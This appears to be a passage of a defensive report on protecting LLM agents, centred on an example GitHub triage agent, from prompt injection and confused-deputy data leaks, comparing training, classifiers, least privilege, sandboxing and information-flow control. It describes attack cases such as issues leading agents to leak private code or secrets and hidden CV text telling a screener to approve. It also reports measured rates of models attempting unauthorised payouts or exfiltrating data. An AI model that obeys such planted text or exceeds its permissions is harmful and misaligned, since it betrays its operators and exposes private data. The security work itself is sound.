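*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes the other design, which allows only one source to supply each part of a call. If a user asks an agent to extract tables from PDFs and open an issue in a named repository, text in the PDFs may fill the tables but can't change the repository. To test whether this separation mattered, the researchers treated all the sources as one trusted context, and the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). They did not measure how often complete attacks succeed against a working agent, and left that to later research.

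For acme, the repository name is easy to handle because the maintainers told the agent to search acme/payroll. The text of the comment is harder because it has to answer the stranger's issue and report something about the private code. A rule that excluded either source would also prevent a useful reply.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is a way to mislead the agent, and the confused-deputy problem explains why an attacker would want to. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

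Tymshare's compiler and the forged browser request are confused deputies without prompt injection, as neither involves a language model. Prompt injection can also occur without a confused deputy. For example, hidden text on a public web page could lead a summarising tool with no credentials to praise a bad product. The reader would get a misleading summary, but the page's author would gain no access to anything.

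In an example from The Record, a job candidate hides text in a CV that tells an AI screening system to approve it for interview. If the system only drafts notes for a recruiter, this is prompt injection alone. If the system can issue the invitation itself, this is also a confused-deputy attack, because the candidate has used the employer's authority.

An agent can misuse its access even when nobody is attacking it. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent could mistake a table heading in a PDF for the name of the repository and post the issue in the wrong place. At acme, an honest user might ask whether the date bug affects other projects, and the agent might answer by quoting payroll code. Even a perfect detector of malicious instructions would not block that exchange, because it contains none.

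### Two tests for dangerous combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) treats a set-up as risky if the agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, as it did in the GitHub MCP leak. Developers can check for this combination before they deploy an agent. Willison counts loading an image from a web address, or offering the user a link to click, as external communication, because the address can contain stolen data. He also warns that a vendor can close a leak in its own product but can't protect people who combine tools from several vendors.

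Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which was partly inspired by the trifecta, says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting afresh should not run autonomously. Meta requires at least human approval or some other reliable check.

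The Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta deals only with stolen data and welcomed the addition of "changing state". Suppose acme had an agent that read public issues and could merge code into acme/widget, but couldn't access anything private. The trifecta wouldn't flag this agent, because there is no private data to steal, but the Rule of Two would, provided that acme counts a library other people install as a sensitive system.

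Willison and Meta briefly disputed that proviso. Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes any system that matters, so an agent without it could change things only in a place like an isolated test environment. Meta still changed "safe" to "lower risk".

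Their recommendations also differ. Willison tells people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. Meta permits it under supervision, and also lets an agent exchange one property for another during a session if the change goes only one way. For example, an agent could browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A Hacker News commenter discussing the Invariant Labs test had already similarly proposed treating an agent as "poisoned" once it reads a stranger's issue and restricting its internet access if it then reads private data.

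The acme agent has all three parts of the trifecta and also fails the Rule of Two. Its maintainers could run it only on issues from people they trust, remove its access to acme/payroll, or have someone approve each comment. With a one-way switch, it could answer most bug reports by itself and would lose the ability to comment only in runs where it opened the payroll code.

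## Can the model, or a filter, be relied on to spot the malicious text?

Maintainers who want to keep the agent's access to both repositories might rely on it to recognise a malicious issue and ignore it. Developers train the model to give its operator's instructions priority over anything it reads while working, and they run a classifier, a separate program that looks for signs of an attack in the agent's inputs or outputs. Both defences improved a lot in 2026, and on some tests a single attempt now almost never succeeds. Attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying, and more often still when they can adapt the attack to the defence.

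### Training the model to rank its instructions

In the usual ranking, the operator's instructions come first, the user's come second, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority. The agent should therefore treat an issue as information and not follow any instructions in it.

The program that runs the agent can label each part of the context, for example as tool output, but the model receives the labels and the passages as a single stream. GitHub's permission check refuses a stranger's request for a private file every time, whereas a model has only learned to give a stranger's sentences less weight, and it may do so less reliably when the wording is unlike anything in its training.

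Developers teach the ranking with examples of attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini model on realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker had planted instructions meant to extract sensitive information. The model learned to ignore these and carry on with the user's request. DeepMind reported that attacks succeeded less often afterwards, with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a similar method that uses the company's own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

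The training can't simply teach a model to ignore every request in an issue, because a triage agent is supposed to act on many of them. When a user asks acme to check what happens at the end of February, the agent should look at the date function.

### Running a classifier

A classifier estimates how likely a piece of text is to be an attack. If the estimate is above a threshold, the surrounding program can withhold the text, stop the run or warn someone.

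Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model describes classifiers, called "probes", that inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the default mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an attack must also get past a second classifier, which blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

Whoever runs a content filter has to choose how strict to make it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game". Attackers reword their text, spread it over several fields or surround it with harmless material, and maintainers who respond by tightening the filter eventually block too many genuine posts. Suppose acme receives 1,000 issues a month and one is malicious. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the genuine issues would hold back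 about ten of them. Someone at acme would have to read every flagged issue to look for the attack, which the filter may have missed.

### When the attack looks like ordinary work

Noma's issue in the GitLost test looked like routine business, and it got past GitHub's detection step. Many off-the-shelf detectors also missed the issue that Invariant Labs had planted a year earlier. Invariant Labs argued that general safety training can't prepare a model for the security requirements of every deployment.

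Suppose an issue in acme/widget reports the date bug and asks to see the payroll code that calls the function, so that the writer can suggest a fix. An acme developer who works on both repositories could reasonably ask this, provided the answer stays private, but a stranger who asks is trying to obtain private code. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a classifier that is given only the text can't tell them apart. It would also need information on who wrote the issue, which repositories are private and who can read the reply. Some designs therefore don't depend on recognising attacks.

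Better judgement in the model can also reduce leaks that involve no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. With no confirmation policy in its instructions, Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Results against known attacks

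The newest figures from the large developers come mostly from tests by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

Gray Swan built a benchmark from such attacks. The version Anthropic used has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked well across several models. The attacks are designed to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or destroying files. OpenAI reported results on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

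| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

With one attempt, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. Most of the successful attacks involved operating a computer through its screen, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts. The figure was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use, which are both closer to a triage agent's work.

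The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic's models ran without their special protection against prompt injection, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The Gemini figure also comes from one of Google's competitors. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, may do better (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

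A model's score also depends on how new the attacks are. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the 15-attempt rates published with Opus 5, which were 2.0% for that model and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, Anthropic's report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rates had risen to 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had also changed some test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase, but the rates clearly depend on the test as well as the model.

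### Results against attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks measures how well it handles what people have already tried. But a real attacker can study the defence and look for a way past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass published defences against prompt injection. They criticised the field because most defences no longer face such tests and researchers commonly reuse a fixed set of known malicious prompts. They argued that earlier work on fooling machine-learning systems had already taught the field not to do this, and that prompt injection is the same problem in a new setting.

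In Google's own tests, the simpler defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief. Training helped, but attacks still often succeeded at the time. SecurityWeek reported that one automated attack, which refines its promising attempts, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

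Anthropic's September report includes an adaptive test for coding agents. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it unchanged on the newer models in the same scenarios. It had 200 attempts at each. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
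|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped most of the attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in almost half of the scenarios. Surprisingly, Fable 5.1 did much worse than Sonnet 5 in this test, even though it had the best score on the fixed benchmark.

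Another safeguard may be part of the explanation. When Fable 5.1's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs on the fixed benchmark. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) wrote that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. That isn't true of the Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1 itself accounted for four of the five breaks that Anthropic counted. If it is true of the adaptive coding test, the 9.26% reflects Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5.1, though an operator gets the combination of the two either way.

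Anthropic describes the adaptive test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. Both reasons are weaker for an agent that triages public issues. The stranger can read acme's workflow file and all the agent's replies, and can practise on a copy of the public repository, as Khan did with Cline's. Maintainers might notice a run of odd issues, but the test issues posted in Cline's repository in January didn't lead the company to switch off its triage agent.

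### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers limited comfort when another attempt costs only a few minutes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.5%, this gives 0.5% for one attempt, about 39% for 100 and about 99.3% for 1,000. The attacker needs only one attempt to work, because acme can't take back a salary file once someone has copied it.

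These numbers are only a guide, because real attempts aren't independent. An issue that fails once will often fail again, and some set-ups are much harder to attack than others. In Anthropic's adaptive test, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes succeeded. If each of the 200 attempts at a scenario had independently had that chance, the attacker would have been expected to break about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It broke 18, some of them repeatedly, and never broke the other 22.

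An older result, reported by VentureBeat, supports the same conclusion. An attack on Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth.

The formula can also understate the danger. It assumes that *p* stays the same, but attackers learn from their failures, as Noma's researchers did by rewording their issue. Attackers can also target other organisations that run the same model, whose set-ups may be easier to exploit.

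### What recognition is good for

Both defences are still useful. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell to about one-eighteenth of their earlier rate. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker OpenAI uses in training, so Astra may do less well against unfamiliar ones. But most people who plant text in an issue probably won't have a specially trained attacker or the patience for hundreds of attempts. Google similarly says that its own layers of defence push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect or take more resources.

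Combining the layers can help considerably. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 3.7% of cases without Anthropic's extra protection and in none of 129 scenarios with both the input and output checks running. However, 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true rate is zero. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, a success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with seeing no successes.

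The defences are also easy to adopt. A vendor trains the model once, and every operator benefits without reorganising repositories or tokens. Classifiers need some extra computing and produce some false alarms, but acme could switch one on and keep the payroll check it built the agent to do.

Models and filters that spot malicious text can also stop attacks that use only permissions the agent needs. A stranger's issue might lead acme's agent to post a false security warning in acme/widget, telling users to install a harmful package. The agent has to be able to comment there, and the attack involves no private data, so removing its access to acme/payroll wouldn't help. A model that recognises the instruction and ignores it would prevent the post.

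## How far does narrowing the agent's access go?

If acme's agent can't read acme/payroll, no issue can lead it to publish the salary records, no matter how well the issue is written or how often its author tries. The general rule, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

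The access a triage agent needs is hard to predict. Handling a report of a spelling mistake in the README requires access only to acme/widget, while handling the February date bug requires access to both repositories. The maintainers choose the token before anyone has written the issue, so it has to provide enough access for the most demanding report they want the agent to handle, and every other run gets the same access.

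### Smaller tokens

The narrowest ready-made credential is the GitHub Actions token, which covers one repository. Workflows that ran on Copilot used to also need a stored personal token to authenticate their requests to the model. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that the Actions token could do this instead. That removes one reason to keep a long-lived token, but a workflow that reads a second private repository still needs an extra credential. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends a GitHub App over a personal token for that purpose.

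The workflow's author can also limit the kinds of data the agent reads. GitHub has separate read permissions for code, issues, pull requests, deployments and more. These limits matter even in a public repository, because some of its data is private and useful to an attacker, such as alerts about unfixed weaknesses in the code. GitHub's default set of tools for agents doesn't include access to these alerts, and a triage agent rarely needs it.

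A read-only token stops an agent from pushing code or deleting anything, but it does little to keep private data secret. The agent in the GitLost test had read-only permissions and still leaked a private file.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that leaves the token unchanged but restricts what the agent can do with it. A program outside the model compares the tool calls in a session. If a call acts on a repository whose name or owner differs from that in an earlier call, the program refuses it with the message "You can access only one repo per session."

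In the Pac-Man test, the agent's first call listed the issues in the public game repository. Under the rule, its next call, to a private repository, would have failed, so no private data would have entered the context. The rule would also stop a session that began in a private repository from later opening a pull request in a public one. A developer with forty private repositories could keep one broad token and work on any of them, one repository per session, which is more convenient than making forty tokens.

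The rule does not depend on who wrote the text in the context or which repositories are private, so it also blocks harmless work, such as comparing two public libraries or copying a colleague's fix from one private project to another. At acme it would block the search of acme/payroll in every run, including the one started by an honest report of the date bug. Invariant Labs criticised ordinary token permissions as too rigid and wrote that its own approach keeps full functionality "within authorized boundaries". That is true for work inside one repository, but the rule is as rigid as token permissions for work that spans two.

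The rule also leaves some gaps. It compares only the calls on its list of repository actions, so whoever writes the list has to include every tool that can reach a repository. It doesn't protect the security alerts, which are in the same repository as the public issues. It also works only if sessions are separate. If an agent saves notes in one session and reads them in the next, the notes can carry over private data or a stranger's instructions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) calls one form of this "cache poisoning", in which a more trusted run uses what a less trusted run wrote to a shared store.

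### How GitHub Agentic Workflows confine the agent

GitHub built its own product on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the company explains that the parts of an ordinary Actions job all trust one another, so a misled agent could read other components' credentials and contact any address on the internet. Agentic Workflows split the job into stages with different permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the sequence:

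1. Before the agent starts, a fixed program can check the role of whoever triggered the run. It also cleans the text of the issue, for example by removing links to unapproved sites and cutting very long posts.
2. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the host machine, with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall allows it to contact only listed internet domains.
3. Other containers hold the credentials. One adds the key for the model to the agent's requests, and another, the MCP gateway, starts the servers that use the GitHub token.
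4. When the agent wants to post a comment, it calls a tool that records the proposal in a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
5. After the agent has finished, a second AI agent examines the proposals for leaked credentials, malicious code and breaches of policy. It can't write to GitHub either, and if it finds a threat the workflow normally stops.
6. A last job, which does have write permission, checks the proposals against the author's limits, cleans them again and carries them out.

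GitHub calls the system of held and checked writes "safe outputs". The author declares which kinds of write the agent may propose and how many, for example three pull requests per run. Unless the author specifies otherwise, the model can comment only on the issue that triggered the run.

This design works well against some of the attacks described earlier. "Comment and Control" led agents to reveal their jobs' secrets, and an agent that never receives the secrets can't reveal them. The intruder at Cline probably moved from the triage job to the publishing credentials, which would have been much harder from a container with no credentials and no write access.

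It does less against a leak like GitLost, because the leak can pass through every stage without breaking a rule. The agent doesn't hold the GitHub token, but the server behind the gateway uses it for the agent's requests, so the agent can still read everything the token covers. The reply goes out through GitHub itself, so the firewall isn't involved. The reply is a comment, which is a kind of write that the workflow's author declared, and it goes to the issue that started the run, which in an attack is the attacker's own. The redaction step searches only for the exact values of the workflow's credentials, so it doesn't catch a salary record.

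That leaves the second AI agent, which by default runs on the same engine as the first. It may well notice a salary file in a public reply. But it has to recognise the leak from the content, so it has the same weaknesses as any model or classifier that screens content for leaks.

GitHub's product page uses the lethal trifecta to explain the design and defines private data as "secrets and credentials", which the sandbox does keep from the agent. Willison's term is broader and includes private files, which the agent can read once the workflow's author supplies a token for them. The safe-outputs specification acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. Monitoring might catch a leaked file quickly, though probably not before someone following the issue has received it by email.

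### What is on by default

Much depends on how each author sets up their workflow. GitHub described the repository settings below in May and June, and the other defaults between September and November, around the general release on 28 October.

| Protection | Default | What the author can change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own permissions | Read-only | Grant direct write access |
| Repositories it can read | The workflow's own and all public ones | Add a token for private ones; restrict the agent to a list |
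| Writes it can propose | Only those the author declares | The kinds and the number |
| Where those writes go | The workflow's own repository | Name other repositories, or let the agent choose any |
| Credentials | Kept from the agent | Pass them to tools, extra steps or custom jobs |
| Network | Firewall on | Add domains, or switch the firewall off |
| Scan of proposed writes | On | Add checks; choose whether a finding blocks the write or sends it for review |
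| Spending per workflow | 5,000 credits ($50) a day | Set another cap |

The second row matters most for private data. A new workflow can't read any private repository except the one it runs in, so the dangerous combination at acme exists only because the maintainers added a token. With the token in place, the agent's tools can by default read any repository it allows. The maintainers can restrict this with the `allowed-repos` setting, which can limit the tools to listed repositories, the current repository or public ones. GitHub Next notes that the setting can narrow what the token allows but never widen it.

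Safe outputs have a setting with the same name, but it controls writing rather than reading. acme could limit reading to its two repositories and still let the agent propose comments anywhere, if somebody gave the write job a broad token and a wildcard target.

GitHub warns in its FAQ that a workflow author who grants direct write permission or adds a custom job creates a route that safe outputs don't control. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) also noted that the protection depends on configuration. Authors can require a reviewer before any write job runs. A filter that hides outsiders' posts is on by default in public repositories, but authors have to turn it off for a triage workflow that accepts reports from everyone.

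The spending cap also limits how often an attacker can try. GitHub's product page shows six sample triage runs that used 256.9 credits in total, or about 43 each. At that rate, the default cap allows roughly 117 runs a day, which is still plenty for a persistent attacker. An attacker who used them all would also leave honest users without triage until credits became available again.

The general release also added stronger isolation. According to Rojas, agents can now run in very small virtual machines, and "enclaves" are designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. A virtual machine makes it harder for an agent to break out of its environment, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking a file through a comment it is permitted to post.

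### Checking the details of each call

A list of tools is a coarse kind of permission. An agent that may issue refunds can send one to the wrong account, and none of the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined checks for this by default. His June paper also presents a remedy, ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and decides on each call in five steps:

1. It refuses any tool that isn't in the policy.
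2. It compares each restricted value, such as an account number, with a list of approved values.
3. For payments, it requires the amount to be an ordinary number below a ceiling.
4. For actions that must not run twice, it requires a key from a trusted source.
5. It refuses everything that hasn't passed, including calls that cause an error in the check itself.

The operator has to write the policy, and no part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise a planted instruction that changes the account number could also add the new number to the approved list.

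ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to get past it. In a second test, an attacking model had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. Of its 40 calls, 29 were unauthorised and ScopeGate refused them, nine were malformed, and two were legitimate and went through. In a third test, a payment agent running on the model Latam-GPT attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked each one.

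Mellafe Zuvic says that these results cover only the attacks he tried. The evidence on legitimate work is even weaker, because it comes from only ten permitted calls. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of them, but even if it refused a quarter of such calls on average, it would still allow ten in a row about one time in eighteen.

The paper also gives a reason not to leave the decision to the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within each group, and all the attacks came from one author's collection. Still, an organisation that triages thousands of issues has an incentive to use a cheap model.

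With a check like this, acme's maintainers could restrict the agent to the folders of acme/payroll that contain source code, which would put the salary records out of reach. GitHub's guide to working across repositories shows how to get a similar result without giving the agent's tools a token for acme/payroll. A fixed step copies chosen folders into the agent's workspace before the agent starts. The worst leak would then be private code, which is still serious but wouldn't expose anyone's pay.

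ScopeGate can't do the same for the comment. It could check the repository and the issue number, but the body is free text, so nobody can list its approved values. ScopeGate's decision also depends only on the call, the policy and the key that prevents repeats, not on who prompted the call. That is enough for payments, because nobody should be sending money to an unapproved account. But at acme, ScopeGate would permit a read of a payroll file whether an honest bug report or an attacker's issue had prompted it.

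### Work that needs several repositories

Narrow tokens would solve most of the problem if agents only ever needed one repository, but software projects depend on one another, and people want agents to work across them. When Agentic Workflows entered public preview, GitHub (2026) quoted Alex Devka of the car retailer Carvana, who welcomed the product partly because it can handle changes that span multiple repositories. GitHub's examples include a workflow that checks a pull request against a shared library and a configuration repository, and one that opens an issue in a central tracker whenever a component's repository receives one.

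Updating a dependency is similar. An agent that changes a function in acme/widget should check whether acme/payroll still works. A support agent may have to read private code or internal notes to answer a customer's question on a public board.

Some of these jobs can be rearranged so that private findings stay private. Acme could split its agent into two workflows. One would run in acme/widget with the standard token, read new issues and reply to them in public. The other would run in acme/payroll on a schedule. By default it could read its own repository and all public ones, so it could look up the same issues without an added token. It could then search the payroll code and open a private issue if it found the date bug there, but it would have no permission to post in acme/widget. Running this workflow in the private repository also keeps its logs private, because anyone with a GitHub account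 can read the logs of a workflow in a public repository.

The stranger's text would still reach an agent that can read the payroll code. It might lead that agent to file a misleading issue, which would waste a maintainer's time, but the stranger couldn't read the result. For the job described so far, this is probably the best arrangement acme could make with access settings alone. It requires a second workflow and adds some delay, but the maintainers would still learn whether payroll has the bug.

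The split stops working when the public answer has to draw on the private material. Suppose acme's payroll team has already written a workaround for the date bug, and the maintainers want the agent to describe it to the person who reported the problem. The agent needs to read acme/payroll and comment on the public issue in the same run. The maintainers can limit it to one private folder and one comment of 500 characters on one issue. This reduces how much a single run can give away, but 500 characters is still more than enough for a password or an employee's salary.

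## How can a rule about provenance stop the leak?

A token gives acme's agent the same access to acme/payroll throughout a run, but provenance gating makes that access depend on what the agent has already read. A program outside the model can let the agent open acme/payroll while the context contains only the maintainers' text, and block access once it also contains a stranger's text.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides the method into three steps. A program labels every piece of data the agent takes in, copies those labels to whatever the agent produces from it, and checks them before each tool call. The program then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. It never has to judge whether an issue looks malicious, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording the issue.

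### Labelling what the agent reads

Each item gets two labels when it enters the agent's context. The integrity label records how far the item is trusted to influence the agent's actions, and the secrecy label records which private source it came from. A stranger's issue in acme/widget has low integrity and no secrecy tags. A payroll script that a maintainer merged has high integrity and the tag "payroll". The labels are independent, so a maintainer's comment can have high integrity even if it is public, and a customer's complaint on a private board can have a secrecy tag and low integrity. Two levels of integrity are enough for acme, though GitHub's system has five.

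The labelling program relies on facts such as who wrote an item and which repository holds it, so a stranger can't raise an issue's integrity by writing in it that a maintainer has approved it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to permissions. Its system accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or the program that runs the agent, so a claim of approval in a document has no effect.

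Labels based on such facts can still be too coarse. Microsoft worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's MCP server. These labels mark files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. The maintainers' own merged code in acme/widget would therefore count as untrusted, while a stranger's email would count as trusted if an employee pasted it into an issue in a private repository.

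### Combining the labels

The model's next tool call may depend on anything in its context. The context as a whole therefore takes the lowest integrity of any item in it, and all of their secrecy tags. If *C* is the context and *x* is an item in it, then:

*I*(*C*) = the minimum of *I*(*x*) over all *x* in *C*

*S*(*C*) = the union of *S*(*x*) over all *x* in *C*

Whatever the model writes next gets the same two labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call this conservative, because a comment might not depend on the private file that the agent read. They accept the imprecision because nobody can trace exactly how inputs influence a language model's output. They also mention research that tries to find which messages affected a response and then regenerates it from those alone, which can justify less restrictive labels.

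Another approach is to compare what the agent sends with what it has read, and block it only when the two match. AGATE does this, but in its tests, data got past the check when the agent rewrote it, and six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios still triggered refusals. A label on the whole context doesn't depend on wording, so if acme's agent translated a salary file into French or reduced it to one sentence, the result would still have the payroll tag.

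Some systems record secrecy as a list of permitted readers. In an example from Microsoft, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya that previews the quarterly sales, and another from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't authorised to know them yet. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex is on both lists, so the agent may not send Marco a reply without asking. As an agent reads more sources, its tags accumulate or its list of readers shrinks, and either way it has fewer places to send what it writes.

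### Where the idea comes from

The method is about fifty years old and comes from military computing. If a system only checks who may open a file, someone cleared to read a secret document can copy it into an unclassified file that anyone can open. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, addressed this in a 1973 model for the Multics operating system. In their model, a program may not read anything above its own security level or write to anything below it (summarised in Williams CS lecture slides, 2023). Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later reversed these rules to protect integrity, so that a program may not read from less trusted sources or write to more trusted places.

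Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the idea a general mathematical form. Denning observed that most access controls check each access but ignore where the information can go afterwards. Her model puts every piece of data in a class and specifies which classes may flow into which others. Anything computed from several inputs goes in the least restrictive class that all of them may flow into. A context label changes by the same rule after each read. Classes that can always be combined this way form a lattice, and Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) describes Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation of such models.

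In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) found the earlier models too rigid for people who share data without fully trusting one another. In their model, a label records who owns the data and who may read it. Owners can release their own data without a central authority, but releasing data derived from several owners' information requires all of them to agree. GitHub Next cites decentralised information flow control as the basis of GitHub's filter.

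### Three rules

The reference monitor is the program that compares the labels before each call. GitHub Next's monitor only checks whether one set of tags contains another, so it doesn't need any information about what the tags mean. Separate programs, called guards, handle the details of each data source and attach the tags. Developers can add a new source, such as a company's bug tracker, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. This keeps the monitor small, which makes it easier to inspect for mistakes.

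Acme's maintainers would have to choose three settings. For each private source *p*, they set the lowest integrity a context may have when the agent reads it, *R*(*p*). For each sink *k*, meaning a place the agent can send data, they list the secrecy tags it accepts, *A*(*k*). For each repository *t*, they set the lowest integrity a context may have when the agent writes there from a task in another repository, *W*(*t*). The monitor then applies three rules:

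- **The read rule:** the agent may read a private source *p* only if *I*(*C*) ≥ *R*(*p*). Once the context is less trusted than the source requires, the monitor refuses the read.
- **The secrecy rule:** the agent may write to a sink *k* only if *S*(*C*) ⊆ *A*(*k*). The sink has to accept every secrecy tag in the context.
- **The cross-repository rule:** the agent may write to a repository *t*, other than the one its task concerns, only if *I*(*C*) ≥ *W*(*t*). A context that is less trusted than the target can't change it.

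The secrecy rule is Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing to a lower secrecy level. The cross-repository rule is Biba's ban on writing to a more trusted place. It applies only to writes to other repositories, so the agent can still answer strangers in the repository where they posted.

The read rule is less traditional because it checks whose text has influenced the reader. Bell and LaPadula's check on reading concerns the reader's clearance, which acme's token already covers. Costa and colleagues have a similar policy, under which an agent may make a "consequential" tool call only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. The read rule treats opening a private file as one of these calls.

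### The acme run in two orders

Suppose acme requires high integrity to read acme/payroll or to write to it from elsewhere, and public comments accept no secrecy tags. Opening an issue starts the workflow, so the stranger's text normally enters the context first. The labels show the state after each step, and ∅ means no tags.

| Step | What the agent does | Monitor's decision | Integrity | Secrecy |
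|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the maintainers' instructions | None needed | High | ∅ |
| 1 | Reads the stranger's issue | Permits | Low | ∅ |
| 2 | Searches the code in acme/widget | Permits | Low | ∅ |
| 3 | Tries to search acme/payroll | Refuses, under the read rule | Low | ∅ |
| 4 | Comments on the issue | Permits | Low | ∅ |

The code in acme/widget has high integrity, but reading it at step 2 doesn't restore the context's integrity, because the issue is still in the context. At step 3, the read rule stops the attack before any private data enters the context. The agent can still reply using what it found in the public code.

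Now suppose the maintainers want to save time, so they change the instructions to start each run by loading a file from acme/payroll that lists the library functions payroll uses.

| Step | What the agent does | Monitor's decision | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the maintainers' instructions | None needed | High | ∅ |
| 1 | Reads the list in acme/payroll | Permits | High | {payroll} |
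| 2 | Reads the stranger's issue | Permits | Low | {payroll} |
| 3 | Tries to open the salary records | Refuses, under the read rule | Low | {payroll} |
| 4 | Tries to comment on the issue | Refuses, under the secrecy rule | Low | {payroll} |
| 5 | Tries to open an issue in acme/payroll | Refuses, under the cross-repository rule | Low | {payroll} |

The read rule still protects the salary records, but it can't remove the list the agent loaded at step 1. If the maintainers had loaded the whole payroll folder, the salaries would already be in the context when the stranger's text arrived. Only the secrecy rule could then keep them out of a public comment.

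The secrecy rule by itself would prevent the public comment in both orders. Without the read rule, the agent in the first run would open acme/payroll at step 3, the context would pick up the payroll tag, and the monitor would refuse the comment at step 4. Microsoft's policy for the Invariant Labs attack likewise forbids a public post from a context that is both untrusted and private.

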